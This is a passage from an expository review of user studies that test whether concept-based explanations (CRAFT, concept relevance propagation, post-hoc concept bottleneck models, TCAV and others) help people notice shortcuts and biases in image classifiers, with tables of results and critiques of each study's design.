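The next table shows the utility scores for several explanations, where a score of 1 means the explanation made no difference. Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad are common heatmap methods.

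| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map unrelated to the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, full version | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

The full version of CRAFT shows each discovered concept with a heatmap. Without the heatmaps, CRAFT scored 1.38 for huskies and wolves, only slightly above Grad-CAM. Most of its lead over ordinary heatmaps therefore seems to come from combining concepts with heatmaps, not from the concepts alone.

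The results also don't fit the usual argument for concepts very well. Colin and colleagues investigated why heatmaps had failed with the foxes. The heatmaps' faithfulness to the model, by a standard automatic measure, didn't explain the failure. Failure correlated instead with how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The researchers suggested that people in such cases need to know what the model detects as well as where.

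Concepts are supposed to supply that, so CRAFT's advantage should have been largest with the foxes. Instead it was largest with huskies and wolves, where heatmaps already worked. For leaves, CRAFT barely beat the best heatmaps. With the foxes, people who had studied CRAFT explanations correctly predicted 52.2% of the model's answers and those who had studied ACE explanations predicted 47.0%, compared with 59.9% for people who had seen no explanation.

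The result for the foxes may be due to the classifier rather than the explanations. Nobody planted a bias in it, and it may confuse the two species for many small reasons that no simple rule covers. In that case, 15 images would not be enough to learn its behaviour, whatever explanation came with them. But real models can fail in this way too.

Another weakness is that Fel and colleagues seem to have compared their new participants with a group from an earlier study by Colin and colleagues, which several of the same researchers had conducted. The scores for people without explanations are identical in both papers, and Fel and colleagues list new participants only for the concept displays. The new groups were also small, with 22 to 32 people each.

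Scores with the block animals give a rough idea of how much a change of participants could matter. With the sorted grid, Sixt and colleagues' preliminary group scored 73.4% and their later group 80.8%. A seven-point difference between groups could explain nearly all of CRAFT's loss with the foxes, but not its 33-point gain with huskies and wolves. If CRAFT's participants had been more capable than the earlier ones, they should also have done better with the foxes.

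Recruiting new participants for every group avoids this problem. *VisionLogic* (2025) did this when it repeated the test with 161 people for wolves and 190 for red foxes, split between a baseline, a control, ACE, CRAFT and its own new method.

### A black border

The other positive result comes from Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*. Their method builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, a way of making heatmaps. It starts with the network's score for a class and passes it backwards through the layers. Each neuron divides the relevance it receives among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

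R(input) = (contribution of that input / total contribution) × R(neuron)

For example, if a neuron has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1 to its activation, the inputs receive relevances of 4 and 2. At the end, every pixel has a share of the original score, but that share combines relevance from all the network's features.

Concept relevance propagation produces a heatmap for a single channel (one of a layer's feature detectors). At a chosen layer, it keeps that channel's relevance, sets the rest to zero and continues propagating relevance backwards through the model. To help people understand what the channel detects, it also displays image patches for which the channel contributed most to the prediction. The method therefore treats a channel as a discovered concept, and a person has to recognise what the patches have in common.

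Achtibat and colleagues trained two image classifiers for their user study. In the first classifier's training data, only pictures from 30 classes had a thick black border, so the border was a useful shortcut. In the second classifier's training data, every picture had the border, so it didn't help predict the class. The researchers then put the border on all the test images. Participants looked at an explanation and answered yes or no when asked whether the border had affected the prediction.

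The study had 125 online workers, 25 for each of five explanation methods. Each worker judged 14 images, seven from each classifier. Workers who used concept relevance propagation were right 80.9% of the time, compared with 63.7% for Grad-CAM and between 52% and 58% for the other three heatmap methods.

With concept relevance propagation, people detected 89% of the cases in which the border mattered and correctly answered no in 73% of those in which it didn't, compared with 75% and 53% with Grad-CAM. Since the concept group did better on both, its advantage didn't come from a tendency to answer yes. It still wrongly answered yes in more than a quarter of the cases in which the border didn't matter, which would mean many false alarms if most of the models someone inspects are sound.

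Participants' impressions were again a poor guide to their results. The most confident group had the worst results, barely better than guessing. Concept relevance propagation produced the best results but was rated the least clear.

The text labels make the result hard to interpret. A captioning tool wrote a short description of each concept, and the researchers, who knew about the border, refined the descriptions where they thought it necessary. The heatmap groups got no text, so part of the improvement may come from the descriptions rather than the discovered concepts. People using the method on an unfamiliar model would not have labels refined by someone who already knew the answer.

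The researchers also write that they chose 25 people per group so that the differences in accuracy would be statistically significant. This could mean that they kept recruiting until the differences were significant, which would be a problem, or that they calculated the group size in advance. In either case, the 17-point gap with Grad-CAM is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be pure chance.

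No group saw the model's outputs alone. A group shown only the bordered images and the model's answers would probably have scored about 50%, because it would have had almost no evidence of whether the border mattered. But a person with access to the model could crop the border off and see whether the model's score changed. Achtibat and colleagues did this to choose the test images. Cropping lowered the model's score by 31% on average when the border mattered and by 0.3% when it didn't, so a participant who had seen those numbers could have answered every question correctly. When someone already suspects a flaw and can remove it from the image, the outputs are more informative than any of the explanations in this study.

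### Could the control groups or the questions explain the conflict?

One difference between the studies is how much people could learn without an explanation. Sixt and colleagues gave their control group 50 images sorted by the network's certainty, while the group in the husky test had 15 images in batches of five. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzes two studies of AI-assisted decisions, neither of them about concepts, and finds that the two tasks differed substantially in how much an explanation could add to what people managed without one. The paper recommends first testing some participants without explanations, as Sixt and colleagues did in their preliminary study.

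A weak control group makes an explanation look better, but it doesn't seem to have determined whether the concepts beat the control here. If the two control groups had swapped scores, CRAFT would still have outperformed its control, with 94.5% against 80.8% (a utility of 1.17), and the block-animal concepts would still have done worse than theirs, with 32.2% against 61.6%. The tasks are too different for these numbers to mean much individually, but they do suggest that the control condition affects the size of the benefit more than its direction.

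The questions differed even more. To predict the husky classifier's output, people needed one good rule, such as "snow means wolf". For the black border, they answered one yes-or-no question about a flaw that the researchers had already named. For the block animals, they had to judge five attributes separately, including two that the network ignored.

A prediction test could have missed the colour bias of the block animals. Someone who had learned only the rule about the legs could have predicted most of the network's answers, since changing the colour flipped just 7% of them. Judging each attribute separately is harder and closer to what an auditor has to do.

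Even that task was easier than the engineer's task with the knee X-rays. The questionnaire named all five attributes, which is like telling the engineer to check for hospital tags. It also didn't ask whether the model should be used. Sixt and colleagues had asked that in pilot studies, but participants called a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

The difficulty of the question explains some of the gap, because people can score higher on an easier one. It doesn't explain why people who saw concepts did worse than people who guessed, because those who saw the sorted grid got 81% right on the same five questions.

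### Who ran the test?

Researchers who introduce a concept method tend to report that it beats the alternatives. Fel and colleagues and Achtibat and colleagues both tested their own methods. ACE, an older method, gives an idea of what happens when other people test a method. In the study by Fel and colleagues, it scored 1.15 for huskies, 1.05 for leaves and 0.78 for foxes, so it helped modestly with huskies and did harm with foxes.

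This can happen without any cheating. Researchers know how to set up their own method, choose tasks that suit it, and notice when one of its displays looks confusing, but they may not take the same care with a rival method. The newer methods may also really be better than ACE. The present studies can't separate these explanations, because the people who developed the newer methods also ran the tests.

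Sixt and colleagues also had an interest in the outcome. They were proposing the sorted grid as a standard that other methods should have to beat, and they predicted before collecting the data that concepts would do worse. But they had preregistered their main comparisons, and they reported that the counterfactuals, for which they had trained a special network, didn't significantly beat the grid. The TCAV study by Adebayo and colleagues is another reason not to attribute everything to self-interest, because TCAV's lead author co-wrote it and it found TCAV ineffective for people who weren't given a warning.

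The negative result seems to have had little influence on the case for concepts. Fel and colleagues cite the block-animal study among the evidence that heatmaps are of limited help, but the study tested counterfactuals and discovered concepts, not ordinary heatmaps, and the concepts did very badly.

### Flaws that can be cropped out

A more promising explanation is that the flaws in the positive studies occupied separate regions of the image, such as the snow around the wolf or the border around the whole picture. But a block's colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so highlighting the block can't show people which of the two matters. Sixt and colleagues designed the animals with this problem in mind and gave it in advance as their reason for expecting concepts to fail.

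The benchmark results fit this explanation fairly well. CRAFT helped people greatly when the network used the background, slightly when they had to find details within a leaf, and not at all when they had to distinguish two similar foxes. The legs of the block animals are a related case, because their position relative to the spine matters and a patch of a leg cannot show that by itself.

This explanation doesn't account for the results on the background of the block animals. The background doesn't overlap with the animal, so a good concept display should have made it easy to judge, but people got it wrong more often than any other attribute.

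In principle, people can also identify a discovered concept when attributes overlap. If the five example images in a row showed blue cubes, blue spheres and blue animals in different postures, people could work out that the concept was "blue" even though the highlight covered the whole animal. Overlap makes the task harder, but whether people can solve it depends on how well the method separates the concepts and which examples it shows.

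### Concepts that barely track the output

The concepts in the block-animal study were probably not very good. Sixt and colleagues adapted a method that, like CRAFT, relies on matrix factorisation without negative entries. That restriction tends to make the concepts recognisable, but they had to drop it because their network had negative activations. They also needed an unusual network that they could run backwards to produce the counterfactuals, and they took the concepts from a layer roughly halfway through it.

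They extracted ten concepts and showed participants the five that correlated most strongly with the network's score. The correlations were between 0.21 and 0.34, so each concept on its own accounted for between 4% and 12% of the variation in the score (the square of the correlation). Participants were supposed to infer what determined the network's answer from pictures of things only loosely related to that answer.

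This could explain the mistakes about the background. A network's middle layer may well represent the background even if the final answer doesn't depend on it. A concept display that highlights the background would then accurately show what the layer represents but mislead people about how the network made its decision. CRAFT ranks concepts by their effect on the output, so it should rank a concept low if the network represents it but doesn't use it.

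Other comparisons confirm that the extraction method makes a big difference. On the husky and wolf task, with the same classifier, CRAFT's concepts scored 1.38 without their heatmaps and ACE's scored 1.15. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues asked 41 people to match a highlighted part of an image to one of five groups of examples. People chose correctly 70% of the time with the researchers' own method, which uses a modern segmentation model to cut out whole objects and parts. They chose correctly 43% of the time with ACE and 31% with MCD, an earlier method that the new one builds on. Chance was about 20%.

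People said they could recognise about half of MCD's concepts, but many of these looked so similar that people couldn't tell them apart. Grobrügge and colleagues tested only recognition, so their study doesn't show that better concepts help people find more flaws. But someone who can't tell the concepts apart is unlikely to work out which one the model shouldn't be using.

The weak correlations are therefore a strong objection to generalizing from the block-animal study to all discovered concepts, but the study is still relevant. An engineer who runs a discovery method on her own network may also get concepts that are only weakly related to its answers, and the rows of example images will look just as authoritative. Sixt and colleagues picked the most strongly correlated concepts they had, and participants still did worse than people who were shown no concepts. Unlike the participants, the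 engineer can measure how strongly each concept affects the output and discard the weak ones before anyone interprets them.

I think the quality of the concepts and the kind of flaw explain most of the conflict.

Together they explain the direction of the results, while the control groups and the questions mainly affect how large the differences look. The hospital tag is similar to the snow and the black border. It sits in its own corner of the X-ray, so a good discovery method has a fair chance of isolating it, and a grid of X-rays sorted by the model's score might reveal it too. If the model relied on the exposure setting of one hospital's scanner instead, the signal would cover the same pixels as the bone, and the engineer's situation would be closer to that of the people who looked at block animals and concluded that the background mattered.

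## Do people recognise an unwanted concept when they see it?

Once a discovery method has isolated the hospital tag, the engineer still has to decide that an arthritis model shouldn't use it. This step can fail, as participants in Sixt and colleagues' pilot approved even of a model they knew to be biased. How the concept is displayed also seems to matter. Some studies show people a set of pictures and leave them to work out what the pictures have in common, while others give them a list of named concepts and ask which ones should be removed.

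### Five pictures of the same place

Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, tested the picture format on the task of judging whether a trespasser near railway tracks is in danger. The model was imaginary. The researchers chose its answers and explanations, so they controlled exactly what each explanation revealed.

Each of the 59 participants worked through 128 cases. They saw a photograph and the model's classification of it, "dangerous" or "not dangerous", and said whether the classification was right. They then saw five more photographs that supposedly activated the model in a similar way. Participants rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100.

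To read such a display, people have to look for what stays the same, because a feature that the model uses should appear in all five photographs and one that it ignores should vary. Müller and Klausing manipulated four features. In the "same" condition, all five photographs matched the original on that feature, and in the "varied" condition only two or three did. The background is irrelevant to the danger in these photographs, so a careful participant should have preferred the model when the backgrounds varied.

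| Feature | Mean rating, same | Mean rating, varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faces | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

Participants cared about the three relevant features, and cared most about distance. The background made no significant difference. Ratings were slightly higher when it stayed the same, the opposite of what we would expect if people objected to a repeated background. For 40 of the 59 participants, the background changed the average rating by less than five points. Another 14 gave higher ratings when it stayed the same, and only five when it varied. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so this is weak evidence that people like a repeated background. It is much better evidence that very few people object to one.

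The instruction video had even warned participants, using the example of recognising a dog, that concept images can be too similar and that the AI might then fail on other images.

The ratings look worse when the features are combined. When distance and direction both varied but the action stayed the same, people rated the model significantly higher if the background also stayed the same. A model using a shortcut would behave roughly this way, matching the scenery but not where the person is. When all three relevant features stayed the same, the background made no difference to the ratings.

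Müller and Klausing suggest that people replaced a hard question with an easier one. They may have asked whether the background matters for danger, decided that it doesn't, and stopped thinking about it, without asking whether the model should be using the background. Their answer is correct about railways, but it leads them to accept a flawed model.

These ratings only indirectly measure whether people noticed the flaw. "How well has the AI done its job?" covers the verdict as well as the explanation, so someone could notice the repeated background, worry about it, and still give a decent score because the verdict was right. Nobody asked participants directly whether the model relied on the background. Participants might also have noticed the repetition but thought it harmless. The photographs all came from one railway testing facility, so people might have taken the repeated scenery as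 a sign that the collection was small. Müller and Klausing also point out that real train drivers use the surroundings to judge danger, and a layperson might vaguely assume the same.

However, the experiment made the flaw unusually easy to see. A real model might rely on sunny weather or rural scenery, and the photographs would then all show different places.

### Missing tracks and red clothes

*When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (Müller, 2025), an earlier experiment, seems at first to contradict this one. In it, 33 people rated a similar imaginary model on 60 cases. Some of the model's explanations were plainly irrelevant, because their five pictures shared only a surface feature with the original, such as red clothing or sunglasses. These received the lowest average rating, 31.9, compared with 62.8 for pictures that matched the original in both the action and the person's position relative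 to the tracks. So people can penalise a model for using the wrong feature.

But the red clothing probably wasn't what bothered them. Participants also had to name each concept, and only 42% of their labels for the irrelevant displays mentioned the surface feature. Some people just wrote "person" or "man". When they explained their ratings, they usually pointed out that these pictures had no tracks. They seem to have noticed the missing tracks more than the unnecessary surface feature. In the later experiment, every picture included the person and the tracks, and the repeated background was an extra.

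If that's right, people should be better at catching a model that ignores the bone than one that uses both the bone and the tag. The second kind of model may still fail at a new hospital.

The other conditions fit this reading. Pictures with varied actions scored 54.8, not significantly different from the 56.6 for pictures that all showed the same wrong action. When the position relative to the tracks varied, the rating dropped to 39.9. Participants often complained that a display was too imprecise or too mixed, but none complained that one was too precise.

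People's opinion of the verdict also strongly influenced their ratings. When they agreed with the model, the irrelevant displays averaged 44.3 for "dangerous" verdicts and 50.5 for "not dangerous" ones. When they disagreed, even the best-matching displays averaged only 40.7 and 33.1. A right answer based on red clothing therefore scored higher than a wrong answer based on relevant features. This wasn't a mistake by participants, because the instructions let them weigh the verdict and the concept as they liked. But it makes shortcuts harder to catch this way, because a model with a shortcut gives mostly right answers on the usual test images.

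Müller suggests that words might help. A phrase such as "being on tracks" could help people see what a varied set of pictures has in common.

### Crossing names off a list

A named list takes away the work of comparing pictures. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, developed a model that produces such a list and asked people to edit it. An ordinary concept bottleneck model needs training images with a label for every concept. The post-hoc version starts from a finished network and replaces its last step. It measures how far an image's activations point along each concept's vector, then adds up the results:

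score = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b

Here c₁ is the amount of the first concept in the image, w₁ is that concept's weight for the class, and b is a constant. The vectors can be CAVs or come from CLIP, a model that represents images and phrases in the same space, so typing a phrase is enough to define a concept.

Suppose a picture contains 2 units of "keys" and 3 units of "fur", and the weights for the class "keyboard" are 0.5 and 0.8. The keys add 1.0 to the keyboard score and the fur adds 2.4, so the model relies mostly on fur. Someone who finds this suspicious can remove "fur" from every future prediction by setting its weight to zero, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues call pruning.

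The study had nine scenarios. In each, a model sorted images into five classes, one of which was biased. For example, every keyboard in the training images appeared with a cat, and no keyboard in the test images did. Thirty volunteers, all machine learning practitioners or researchers, saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the biased class and selected the ones to remove. They didn't know what the bias was, and they saw no accuracy figures until they had finished all nine scenarios.

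The researchers compared their choices with three alternatives. Random pruning removed the same number of concepts, chosen at random. Greedy pruning removed concepts one at a time, using the test images to find the most helpful one to remove at each step. Fine-tuning retrained the model on images without the bias. The table shows average accuracy on the biased class, in percent. The hybrid model has an extra component that uses the network's activations directly, to make up for anything the concepts leave out.

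| Model | Unedited | Random pruning | Pruning by people | Greedy pruning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts only | 62.0 | 60.4 | 71.9 | 74.0 | 82.4 |
| Hybrid | 64.2 | 62.2 | 73.6 | 76.6 | 85.6 |

The 30 participants removed three to four concepts per scenario on average and took about 34 seconds. All of them improved the models' average accuracy, although only eight improved it in every scenario. Removing concepts at random made the models slightly worse, so the gain came from people's choices and not from having fewer concepts.

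The gain varied a lot between scenarios. For the concepts-only model, accuracy on keyboards rose from 52.0% to 78.7%. Accuracy on televisions, which had always appeared with fireplaces, rose only from 42.0% to 45.9%, but greedy pruning reached just 48.3%, so there was little for people to find. They missed more with couches, which had always appeared with cats. People raised accuracy on couches from 68.0% to 75.1%, while greedy pruning reached 88.2%.

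These results are much more encouraging than the railway results, but the task was also easier. Participants were told to remove concepts that might hinder generalisation, with the suggestion that they remove any that seemed completely unrelated to the class, so they knew that something was wrong and roughly what it looked like. Every scenario also had a biased class, so the study can't show how much people would damage a sound model by removing concepts it needs.

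A rise in accuracy also doesn't prove that someone found the planted bias. The concepts came from a public database of facts about the classes, such as that cats have whiskers, so the planted object may not have been on every list. Removing several related concepts may also help more than removing the one most responsible for the bias. In a separate experiment with ten scenarios and a different set of concepts, Yuksekgonul and colleagues removed only the concept they knew was spurious. Accuracy rose from 65.6% to 68.6%, or to 75.0% when they also scaled up the remaining weights to make up for the removal.

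### A replication that went the other way

Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues (2024), in *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, repeated these experiments and could not reproduce the benefit of editing. In their user study, pruning by people lowered accuracy from 82.2% to 73.3%, which was no better than random pruning (74.1%). In the experiment with a known spurious concept, removing it left accuracy almost unchanged (86.37% before and 86.39% after).

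Greedy pruning also lowered accuracy, to 74.7%, even though it had the test images to guide it. People's judgement is therefore probably not the main problem, and their results don't show that they can't recognise a bad concept. The unedited models also started at a much higher accuracy than in the original study, so they may have had less bias to remove, or the two teams may have measured accuracy differently. Midavaine and colleagues mention missing details and code, which could have led to differences in the setup.

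The failure is still a problem for the original result. If people had removed only concepts irrelevant to a mostly sound model, accuracy should hardly have changed. It fell by nearly nine points, which suggests that they removed something useful or that the concepts' names didn't describe what the model was detecting.

### Removing a concept can leave too little behind

Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, give two reasons why removing concepts can fail even when people choose well. The remaining concepts may carry some of the same information, and a model that relied heavily on the unwanted concepts may not have learned much else. In one of their models, three of the five leading concepts for "waterbird" were "sea", "harbor" and "lake". Someone who sensibly removes these keeps only two of the five, a hooked beak and a "gull-like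 body".

Their method, CBDebug, uses the person's choices to retrain the model. It first records how strongly each unwanted concept is present in every training image. Then it makes a copy of these records in which the class labels are shuffled, so that water no longer goes with waterbirds, and trains a small classifier to tell the real records from the shuffled ones. If the classifier gives a record a probability p of being shuffled, the image gets the weight

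p / (1 − p)

An image that fits the bias might have p = 0.4 and a weight of 0.67, while one that goes against it might have p = 0.8 and a weight of 4. With one user's choices, the average weight was 7.1 for waterbirds on land and 0.6 for waterbirds on water. The method also mixes pictures of the unwanted concepts into low-weight images without changing their labels, which further weakens the link between the concept and the class. It then retrains the model on the new images and weights.

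Six computer science graduate students supplied the human feedback. They inspected PIP-Net models, which represent each concept by the ten image patches that activate it most, and post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which use named concepts. The study therefore allows a rough comparison of pictures and names. The models classified either the Waterbirds images that Vitry and colleagues also used or photographs of cats and dogs, where the spurious signal was an indoor or outdoor setting. The table shows accuracy on the worst-performing group, in percent, using the students' choices.

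| Concepts and task | Original | Removal only | Removal and ordinary retraining | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches, birds | 71.9 | 74.4 | 72.5 | 79.4 |
| Patches, cats and dogs | 52.4 | 55.0 | 53.3 | 57.3 |
| Names, birds | 25.8 | 13.9 | 33.2 | 51.9 |
| Names, cats and dogs | 84.5 | 73.9 | 84.4 | 89.3 |

Removal alone slightly helped the models that used patches but considerably harmed those that used names. Enouen and Galhotra think this is because the patch models used 100 to 200 concepts and the named models only about 10 to 30, so each removal harmed the named models more. This is a second case in which pruning a post-hoc concept bottleneck made it worse, which makes the failed replication less surprising.

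The improvements from CBDebug are useful, but they are not purely a measure of human insight. Learning from Failure, an older method that needs no human feedback, raised the patch model for birds to 75.4%, about half the improvement that CBDebug achieved. The comparisons also don't include CBDebug with randomly chosen concepts, which would have shown how much the students' choices contributed.

The agreement between the two students who inspected each trained model is more informative about recognition. With patches, they agreed 97.9% of the time for birds and 82.4% for cats and dogs, but with names they agreed only 51.4% and 44.8% of the time. Enouen and Galhotra don't explain how they calculated agreement, and it may be easier to agree on a long list that contains many harmless concepts. Even so, a gap this large is surprising if names are supposed to make flaws easier to recognise.

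The instructions probably account for part of it. For patches, students had to mark concepts that did not focus on the right object, and anyone can see whether a patch shows a bird or bamboo. For names, they had to mark concepts that seemed irrelevant or non-causal, which is harder to judge. For example, one of the leading concepts for "landbird" was "tree-clinging-like body". It describes the shape of a bird but also mentions a tree, so sensible people could easily disagree about whether to remove it.

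### A language model in place of the students

Enouen and Galhotra also ran their method without people. They used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, to label each concept as spurious or not, based on the concept's name and a description of the task. The model had no access to the images or the classifier.

With this automated feedback, CBDebug raised the named model's accuracy on the worst group of birds from 25.8% to 58.3%, and on the worst group of cats and dogs from 84.5% to 87.5%. With the students' choices, accuracy had reached 51.9% and 89.3%. These differences are too small to say which feedback was better, especially since results for birds varied widely between the students' sessions (a standard deviation of 16 points). Removal alone was again harmful, and with the automated choices it left accuracy on the worst group of birds at 2.5%.

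Automation also let the researchers test two tasks that the students hadn't worked on. On the CelebA hair task, accuracy on the worst group rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, although average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. For skin lesions, they measured how often the model ranks a malignant lesion above a benign one, where guessing gives 50%. On test images where its shortcuts failed, the original model scored 39.3%. The retrained model scored 58.0%, which is still far too low for clinical use.

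If a language model can do about as well as the students from names alone, then crossing concepts off a list mostly takes general knowledge about the task. People don't need to understand the network to know that a lake isn't part of a bird. But GPT-3.5 had also received a definition that counted anything other than a physical attribute of the object as spurious. That definition works well for lakes and harbours, but it would be less helpful for the celebrity photographs. There, "female face" was one of the leading concepts for blond hair, and a face is a physical attribute of the person but not of the hair.

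### Trusting a model that misreads the cards

In all these studies, people were there to judge the model. In practice, they are more likely to be using it for something else and have to notice along the way that it's wrong. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, studied this situation with concept bottleneck models. They didn't plant a shortcut for people to find, so their results are about trust in a faulty model more than about unwanted concepts. (They also cite the replication by Midavaine and colleagues as if it had confirmed that human pruning works, when it found the opposite.)

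In the larger of the two experiments, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a model. The model predicted concepts, such as the total value of the player's hand, from a picture of the cards and used them to recommend a move. One group saw only the recommendation, and a second also saw the concepts. A third could edit the concepts with sliders and watch the recommendation change, and a fourth had heatmaps as well.

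Half the players had a good model, which recommended the correct move for 98.9% of the test pictures. The other half had a weaker model, which recommended the correct move 81.3% of the time and predicted 96.4% of the concepts correctly. Furby and colleagues had trained it on aces and sevens with a different design from those in the game, so it sometimes misread the cards. In one passage, they mistakenly give 96.4% as the accuracy of its recommendations. Players followed about 75% of the weaker model's advice, so this error makes them look more distrustful than they were.

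Seeing the concepts made players agree with both models more often. Agreement with the good model rose from 79.8% to 84.5%, and agreement with the weaker one from 70.4% to 73.9%. The players' own accuracy also rose, from 84.6% to 91.0% with the good model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with the weaker one. Across both models, these effects were only just significant (p-values of 0.036 and 0.042 in one-sided tests).

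Concepts increased people's agreement with the weaker model, which was faulty but still right about four times out of five. Following it more often could therefore be sensible, and the players did make better moves. Players would show recognition by following the good advice and rejecting the bad, but Furby and colleagues don't report agreement separately for right and wrong recommendations.

The edits are better evidence that players noticed the errors. Among the players with sliders but no heatmaps, 47 of the 73 edits to the weaker model looked like corrections, compared with 11 of 55 for the good model. Players made fewer edits as the games went on, but they kept making about two per move when the model had misread a card. These errors were very easy to recognise because players could check the model's claim about their hand by looking at their cards.

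Correcting the concepts didn't clearly improve their play. Players agreed with the model on 86.7% of the moves where they made edits and 77.1% of other moves, but those who made edits weren't significantly more accurate than those who had sliders and didn't use them. Only 23 of the 52 players with sliders used them, and they may have been the more careful or curious ones, so even a significant difference would have been hard to interpret.

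### Twelve clinicians

The second experiment involved 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each examined ten images and diagnosed either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth that can resemble melanoma. As a second opinion, they saw the model's diagnosis and its predictions for clinical concepts such as "plaque" and "scale". The model's diagnosis was correct for seven of the ten images.

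When clinicians left the concepts unedited, they agreed with the model 81.8% of the time. When they edited at least one concept, they had agreed with its original answer 65.6% of the time. Furby and colleagues interpret the 81.8% as overtrust because it exceeds the model's 70% accuracy. They interpret the 65.6% as a sign that editing brings trust closer to the level the model's accuracy justifies.

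The data don't really support this. Clinicians could choose when to edit, and they probably did so when they already doubted the model, in which case the disagreement would have led to the edits. Agreeing with 70% of a model's answers also shows good judgement only if those answers are correct. Clinicians who edited concepts diagnosed 78.6% of the images correctly, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't, so there is no sign that editing helped them tell good advice from bad. There was also no control condition, because all 12 clinicians saw concepts.

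The clinicians made 93 edits, and the model changed its diagnosis after only 14 of them. If a dermatologist changes the clinical signs and the diagnosis stays the same, the model may not be using those signs as a dermatologist would. The sliders let people discover this possible flaw for themselves, which a static list can't do. But the study didn't examine whether any of the clinicians drew that conclusion.

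### One item at a time

The graduate students agreed far more about patches, so names don't seem to be what makes an unwanted concept easy to recognise. It may be easier when people can judge each concept separately. In the more successful displays, each item contained one thing, and people had to decide whether to keep or remove it. In the railway experiment, the unwanted background was spread over five complete scenes, and participants gave a single grade for everything. This explanation is a guess, because no study has shown people the same concepts in both formats and the experiments differ in other ways too. Repeating the railway experiment with a separate patch for the background and a button to reject it would be an easy way to test it.

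People mostly needed knowledge of the task. They can see without training that a cat isn't part of a keyboard or that a hand of cards adds up to 15. They also need to know that a model shouldn't use something merely because it correlates with the right answer. A general warning about similarity wasn't enough to teach the railway participants this. The students' instructions explained the problem more concretely, with the example of a model that recognised wolves by the snow behind them.

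An engineer with no medical training could reject "hospital tag" from a list of concepts for the knee X-rays, but would probably need a radiographer to judge "high exposure".

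## Can the explanation itself mislead the person using it?

An engineer who strikes "hospital tag" off a list of concepts trusts that the list describes her network correctly. If it doesn't, she can make the wrong decision even with good judgement. She may reject a sound model because "hospital tag" scores high, although the network ignores tags. Or she may approve a flawed model because the list shows only medically relevant concepts such as "bone spurs", when the score labelled "bone spurs" depends on the tag.

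### A score for a colour that the network ignores

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, got TCAV to accuse a sound model with very simple pictures. Each picture showed one bar, and a network had to decide whether it was horizontal or vertical. In the training data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. The network could have used colour as a shortcut, but it learned to ignore it. When the researchers recoloured a bar and left everything else alone, the answer stayed the same. TCAV still gave colour a score of 1.0, the maximum. (Adebayo and colleagues had thought TCAV less prone to false alarms than heatmaps.)

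Goyal and colleagues blame the correlation between colour and class. If the example pictures for "green" come from the same data, about nine in ten show vertical bars, so the CAV will point partly towards "vertical". TCAV counts only the sign of the effect, so even a CAV that points only slightly towards "vertical" can produce a perfect score.

Comparing the score with those of random image sets doesn't catch this error, because the CAV points towards something the network really uses, only under the wrong name. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, found the same problem using artificial pictures of coloured shapes. When colour and shape were independent in the training data, only "stripes" and "triangle" scored high for the class "striped triangles". When triangles were the only shape that could be red, "red" scored high as well, and comparing the scores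 with those of random vectors didn't rule it out. The network correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, so it evidently didn't need red, though red might still have affected its scores slightly.

One quick check is to compare the CAVs with each other. Their cosine similarity is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In data where red and triangles always occurred together, the two CAVs were almost identical. But an auditor can compare only the concepts for which she has collected examples.

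A stronger check is to change the concept in the image and see what the network does. Goyal and colleagues define the causal effect of a concept C as

effect = average f(image with C) − average f(image without C)

where everything else in the image stays the same. For the coloured bars, the effect was zero. If pasting a tag onto the knee X-rays raised the average arthritis score from 0.3 to 0.8, the effect would be 0.5, and the engineer would have her answer without fitting a CAV.

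However, she must already suspect the tag and be able to edit it. A worn joint is much harder to add or remove than a tag. An image generator might make such edits, but Goyal and colleagues warn that a generator can learn the same correlations and add cars when asked for bicycles. An average can also hide opposite effects, for example if the tag raises the score for old patients and lowers it for young ones.

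It can even be unclear what "everything else" should include. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) examines a model that predicts attractiveness from photographs of faces. Make-up had a larger effect when the analysis let it alter how the nose and eyebrows looked than when only the make-up changed. Two careful auditors could therefore report different effects for the same model.

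### A horse detector that never saw a horse

Before using a CAV, people usually check how accurately it separates images with the concept from images without it. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, show how little this accuracy can mean. For each of 148 objects, they built what they call a false-positive CAV. For "horse", the procedure is as follows:

1. Fit an ordinary CAV with 50 images that contain a horse and 50 that don't.
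2. Run it on more images without horses and collect 50 that it mistakes for horse images.
3. Fit a second CAV with these 50 mistakes labelled as "horse" and the original 50 horse-free images labelled as "not horse".
4. Test both CAVs on the same new images, half of which contain a horse.

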